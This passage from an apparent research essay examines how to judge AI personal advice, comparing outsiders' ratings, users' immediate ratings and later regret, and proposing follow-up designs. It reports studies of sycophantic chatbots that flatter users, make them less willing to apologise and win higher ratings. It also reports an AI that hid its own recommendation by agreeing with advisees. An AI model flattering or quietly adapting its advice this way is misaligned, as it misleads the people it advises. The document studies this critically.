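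The same split appears between the rules people approve of for everyone and what they would choose for themselves. In one survey from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, 76% of American respondents said it was more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when people imagined riding with someone such as a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

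A stranger who approves of GPT-4's advice to confess is like someone who approves of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians, with the husband in the passenger's position. The stranger may still be right, since the husband's reluctance is self-interested, like the passenger's, and his spouse might fairly complain about it, as the pedestrians might about the passenger's. But the same person can think advice is right and be unwilling to live with it. Researchers could measure this gap by asking half the raters which reply they would recommend and the other half which they would follow.

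### When distance helps

Outsiders do have some advantages. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in 2014 that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own, for example by recognising the limits of their knowledge and considering other points of view. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own case as if from a distance, so an advice-seeker may get some of the benefit without a panel.

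Outsiders can also be better at predicting how things will turn out. In 1999 Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked students, their roommates and their parents how long the students' current romantic relationships would last. The students were the most confident and the least accurate. They had the information they needed but focused on their relationships' strengths. The best outsiders may be people who have already been through the same thing. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009) had women predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. The women predicted better from another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him than from his photograph and profile. This is another reason for the husband to hear from people who have confessed a similar secret, since they may foresee his regrets better than he can.

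To work out where these advantages apply, suppose the husband will gain G if he confesses and his spouse forgives him, and lose L if the marriage ends. If p is the chance of forgiveness, confession is the better bet for him when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

Suppose outsiders correctly put p at 70%, while the husband, who is frightened, puts it at 50%. If losing the marriage would be as bad for him as forgiveness would be good, he should confess whenever p is above 50%. The two options are then equally good on his own estimate, but confessing is better on the outsiders' estimate. If the loss would be four times as large as the gain, p has to be above 80%, so keeping quiet is better even on the outsiders' estimate. A panel that assumed the loss was only twice the gain would set the threshold at 67% and tell him to confess. In each case, the best decision combines the outsiders'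 estimate of p with the husband's own values for G and L.

This division has exceptions. The husband has lived with his spouse for years and may know things about p that no outsider could. He may also exaggerate L because a large loss gives him a good excuse for keeping quiet. The formula also leaves out whatever he owes his spouse, which impartial outsiders are better placed to judge.

The twenty letters differ in how much of the question outsiders can judge. One woman resold Taylor Swift tickets at a high markup and faced a backlash. As with the letter about beach gear, the answer doesn't depend much on the writer's personal history, so disinterested readers are probably good judges of whether she treated the buyers fairly. A young couple asked whether it is ethical to have children given climate change. Outsiders could correct their facts about the climate and remind them of the child's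 interests. But a panel can only guess how much the couple want to be parents and how much worry they could bear on a child's behalf, and its members would mostly base their guesses on their own families.

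## What advice-seekers say at the time and afterwards

Researchers could ask the young couple how much they want to be parents instead of guessing. Several recent studies have asked people to judge the advice a chatbot gave them about their own quarrels, careers or money, and their judgments depend on when researchers ask. Some of these people had acted on the advice.

### Judgments made straight away

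Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it in a live chat with an AI model. Half, chosen at random, got a model that endorsed what they had done, and the other half got one that expressed disapproval. The endorsing model showed *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of good advice.

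After the chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Being less willing to make amends may not always have been worse, because nobody established who was at fault in these conflicts, and some participants may have owed no apology.

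In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit posts, in which commenters had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in all three experiments, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
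| Willing to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Sycophancy's effect on people with a real conflict was about half, or a little more than half, its effect on people imagining one. If that holds generally, panelists who imagine themselves as the husband will overestimate how far a flattering reply would sway him. But the comparison is imperfect, because the people imagining a conflict read a single reply instead of having a chat, and the conflicts were different.

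Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral model, so part of the difference they found may have come from the disapproving model making people more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model. The two studies measured different outcomes, but this result suggests some caution about how much harm a single flattering chat does.

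Advice-seekers can also prefer an adviser who has no measurable effect on their decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* includes an experiment in which participants split a £97 lottery prize with a charity. They rated the AI adviser 5.82 out of 7 for rationality and 5.64 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.45 and 4.35 for the human advisers. They also found the AI's advice more convincing. Yet participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences between these donations were not statistically significant.

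The 95% confidence interval for the difference in donations between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI may still have cut donations by a third, or it may have had no effect. The human advisers were also a weak comparison, since they were other participants who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525.

The AI affirmed what the advisee was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Advisees noticed that the AI agreed with them more. But the more an adviser of either kind seemed to agree, the less manipulative advisees found it, with a correlation of about −0.4. This is partly sensible, since someone who supports your plan isn't trying to talk you out of it. But agreement can also hide what an adviser would otherwise recommend. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money,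 it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It had apparently adjusted to the people it was talking to, and they couldn't have known this from their own chats.

### Thumbs up on Claude.ai

Unlike the recruited participants in these experiments, the people studied in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) had gone to a chatbot of their own accord. The researchers used 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai in December 2025 to study how often such conversations disempower people, meaning that they lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

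The researchers could seldom tell a user's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms. *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. Another AI model graded this potential in each conversation as absent if Claude helped the user clarify their own values, moderate if Claude became the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically relied on Claude for moral judgment. In a typical severe case, a user kept asking questions like "am I wrong" about a relationship, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or told the user to leave.

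Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of potential and across subjects. It doesn't show that users approved of being harmed. Doctors have a similar potential to distort their patients' decisions, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and most patients are better off for seeing one. Some of the users who asked Claude for a moral verdict probably got a sound one and were grateful. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that turned the question back to them. The finding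 does show that a thumbs up can't be used to screen out conversations in which someone has stopped judging for themselves.

### Judgments made after acting

Some Claude users came back to the conversation after following its advice. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner, an ex or a relative. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The messages had often made things worse, and some recipients had blocked the sender.

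These users might have regretted the wording, the decision to write, or only the reply they got. If GPT-4 drafted the trust-fund husband's confession, he could still think he was right to confess but wish he had written it himself, particularly if his spouse noticed that he hadn't. Researchers would have to ask separately about the advice and the drafted message.

Regret of this kind rarely appears in the data. Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. The true number is probably higher, because researchers can count a case only if the user returns to the same conversation and complains. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted, but someone who has adopted Claude's view of a partner has no reason to return and object.

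The ratings fit this explanation. Among the rated conversations, those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments got far fewer thumbs up than average, partly because expressions of regret counted as signs. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got more thumbs up than average. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason yet to regret the conversation.

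### Judgments made weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of all participants answered planned follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

When asked later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that some of the advice was easy to follow or that people like to say they followed it. Even for the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

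Participants had also rated the advice immediately after the conversation. Their intention to follow it predicted whether they did, and how surprising they found it was a weaker predictor. With these two accounted for, their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not measurably improve the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, participants were more likely to have followed advice from conversations with more flattery.

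At the follow-up, participants answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Those who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher out of 5 than those who had not, but the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. On a broader measure of well-being, people who had discussed a problem did slightly worse than the hobby group immediately afterwards, and no differently two to three weeks later. Purpose-built tools may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of one such tool that slightly improved students' resilience, mindfulness and flourishing.

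Neither trial tells us whether people still accepted the advice. The husband could endorse it and still feel dreadful three weeks after confessing.

In the longest study of sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed situations in which someone was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some damage.

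After each session, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were more determined to act on the advice than people with either of the other AIs. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their real-world social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and the researchers had classed this outcome as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

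In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three styles on a problem of their own, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So the same advice-seeker can prefer one style and find another's advice more useful, even when asked about both on the same day.

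Approval can fade with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some versions tried to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings, and others avoided this. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. The researchers conclude that short-term preferences overestimate long-term approval.

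That conclusion applies more to charm than to usefulness. The two kinds of AI got similar helpfulness ratings throughout the month. Over that time, ratings for conversations about emotional and personal matters fell by roughly 5 points relative to those for conversations about politics. But in the shorter study by Akbulut and colleagues, people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days found it a little more useful each day. Perhaps usefulness rises while people learn what to ask and falls once the advice becomes repetitive, but the studies used different models and questions.

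### The observer gap and the time gap

A panel's rating differs from reflective endorsement in two ways. The *observer gap* is the difference between what third parties think of an answer and what the advice-seeker thinks of it at the same moment. The *time gap* is the difference between the advice-seeker's first judgment and their judgment after time and thought. The table shows how close each study came to measuring these gaps. Its first two rows are studies from earlier sections.

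| Study | Observer gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Numaya and colleagues (outsiders and chatbot users) | Measured | Not measured |
| Liang, Hu and colleagues (shopping assistants) | Not measured | Measured, with pretend customers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not measured on the same conflicts | Not measured |
| Sharma and colleagues | An AI graded risk and users gave a thumbs up or down | Only for users who came back |
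| Luettgau and colleagues | An AI graded harm and flattery, not quality | Asked later about following the advice and feeling better |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Not measured | Followed people, but didn't have them rate old advice again |
| Kirk and colleagues | Not measured | Same people, but a new conversation each day |

None of these studies measured both gaps on the same answers. Luettgau and colleagues came closest because they had transcripts, immediate ratings and a follow-up for the same conversations. A panel rating those transcripts would have supplied most of the missing data.

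Measuring only one gap can mislead. Suppose that a panel and a group of advice-seekers rate the same replies out of 7, once immediately and once three months later, with these invented results:

| | Immediately | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Advice-seekers | 5.8 | 4.6 |

In the first round, the panel rated the advice 0.4 points lower than the advice-seekers did. The advice-seekers later lowered their ratings by 1.2 points, so the panel's first rating was 0.8 points too generous when judged against their later view. It was still closer to that view than the advice-seekers' own first ratings were.

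The two gaps can also compound. Take the correlations of 0.35 and 0.14 that Numaya and colleagues found between outsiders' and users' ratings of informational and emotional chats. Suppose that advice-seekers' first and later ratings have a correlation of 0.5, and that a panel can predict the later rating only in so far as it predicts the first. The panel's correlation with the later rating is then the product of the two:

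0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175, or 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07

Either figure would make the panel almost useless for judging a single reply. But the second assumption could easily be wrong. Panellists may see a fault that the husband will notice only when he tries to act on the advice, much as students' roommates foresaw the end of relationships the students thought would last. In that case the panel could predict his later view better than his first one. We would need a study that measured all of these ratings to find out.

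### Regret as evidence of bad advice

Even a perfect follow-up would record later opinions, which have their own faults. One is that people judge decisions by how they turned out. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told people about decisions, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, and their outcomes. People thought the decision was better when the patient survived, even though the surgeon had known the same things in either case. Participants who were asked said the outcome shouldn't count.

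Bad luck can make good advice look worse than bad advice. Suppose that confessing is the right decision for every husband in a large group, and that 70% of the spouses forgive them. If half of the husbands whose marriages end regret the advice, and 5% of the others do, the share with regrets is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.185

or 18.5%. Among husbands whom another adviser told to keep quiet, perhaps only 10% have regrets after a month, because for most of them nothing has happened. A ranking by regret would favour the second adviser. With enough people, luck averages out between two advisers who recommend equally risky things, but it will still count against the one who recommends taking a risk.

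Advice-seekers' answers may also depend on when they are asked. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1994 that in the short run people mostly regret things they did, while in the long run they mostly regret things they failed to do. If so, a follow-up after two weeks is biased towards advice to do nothing. The husband might be relieved for months that he kept his secret, but wish at 70 that he had revealed it.

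### Satisfaction as evidence of good advice

Satisfaction can come from making the best of things. In an experiment that Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, photography students chose one of two prints to keep. Students who couldn't swap prints later liked theirs more than those who could. The husband can't take back his confession either, so he may become content with it for much the same reason.

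Some decisions lead people to approve of them afterwards. In a 2009 paper on the thought "I'll be glad I did it", the philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenager who decides to have a baby. She will love the child and be glad that the child exists, but it doesn't follow that she should have become a mother so young. Similarly, the couple worried about climate change will almost certainly be glad if they have a child, and if they don't, they may well build a life they prefer to parenthood. They could therefore come to approve of advice in either direction. To learn anything from that approval, researchers would have to ask whether the reasons in the advice still seem good, as well as whether the couple are happy with the result.

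### When the advice changes the judge

The advice may also change the values that the person later uses to judge it. Chatbots have shifted people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, and there are signs that they affect other standards too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people chatted with ChatGPT every day for 28 days and said before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Their preferences shifted even when they would not have chosen the AI. In the three-week study, participants with a sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. If they judged its advice again at that point, they would be used to the AI and would have fewer second opinions.

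A change of values isn't always a fault. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers over four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal. The group with the agent became less committed to their career plans. The agent may have unsettled people who had chosen well, or helped people see that they had never really chosen. The commitment score would fall in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to ask participants what had changed their minds and whether it still seemed a good reason.

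### What a follow-up should ask

These problems suggest questioning the husband at four points.

1. Before he reads any advice, researchers ask what matters most to him in the decision and what he would most regret. They can then compare his later verdict with his earlier priorities.
2. A week or two after he reads the reply, but before he acts, they show it to him again with the strongest case against it and anything important that it left out, such as the invented job. They ask whether he still accepts the advice, and for what reasons. He doesn't yet know how things will turn out, so luck can't affect this answer.
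3. After he has acted, or decided not to, they ask what he did and how it went. As a separate question, they ask whether he would want the same advice again if he knew only what he knew then.
4. Some months later, they repeat the questions about the advice and about his priorities. If his priorities have changed, they ask what part the adviser played and whether he is comfortable with that.

The second answer is probably the closest to reflective endorsement, but by then he has only imagined confessing. The later answers reflect what he learned by confessing, but also luck and his wish to think well of his own choices. If he accepts the advice at all three points for similar reasons, none of these distortions alone is likely to explain it. If he accepts it before acting and rejects it afterwards, researchers can check whether husbands whose spouses forgave them also changed their minds. If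 they did, the advice had a fault that showed up only in practice. If only the husbands whose marriages ended changed their minds, the outcome is the more likely reason, although the advice may also have understated that risk.

The questions could change a participant's mind, since the strongest case against a reply is itself advice. Researchers could check for this by giving a random half of the participants only the last set of questions. They should also include people who ignored the advice, because a question about "the advice you followed" leaves out anyone who sensibly rejected it after thinking it over. Keeping people in such a study for months would be harder than for weeks, but it may still be possible. Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 for their second session, and only about one participant in twenty failed to return.
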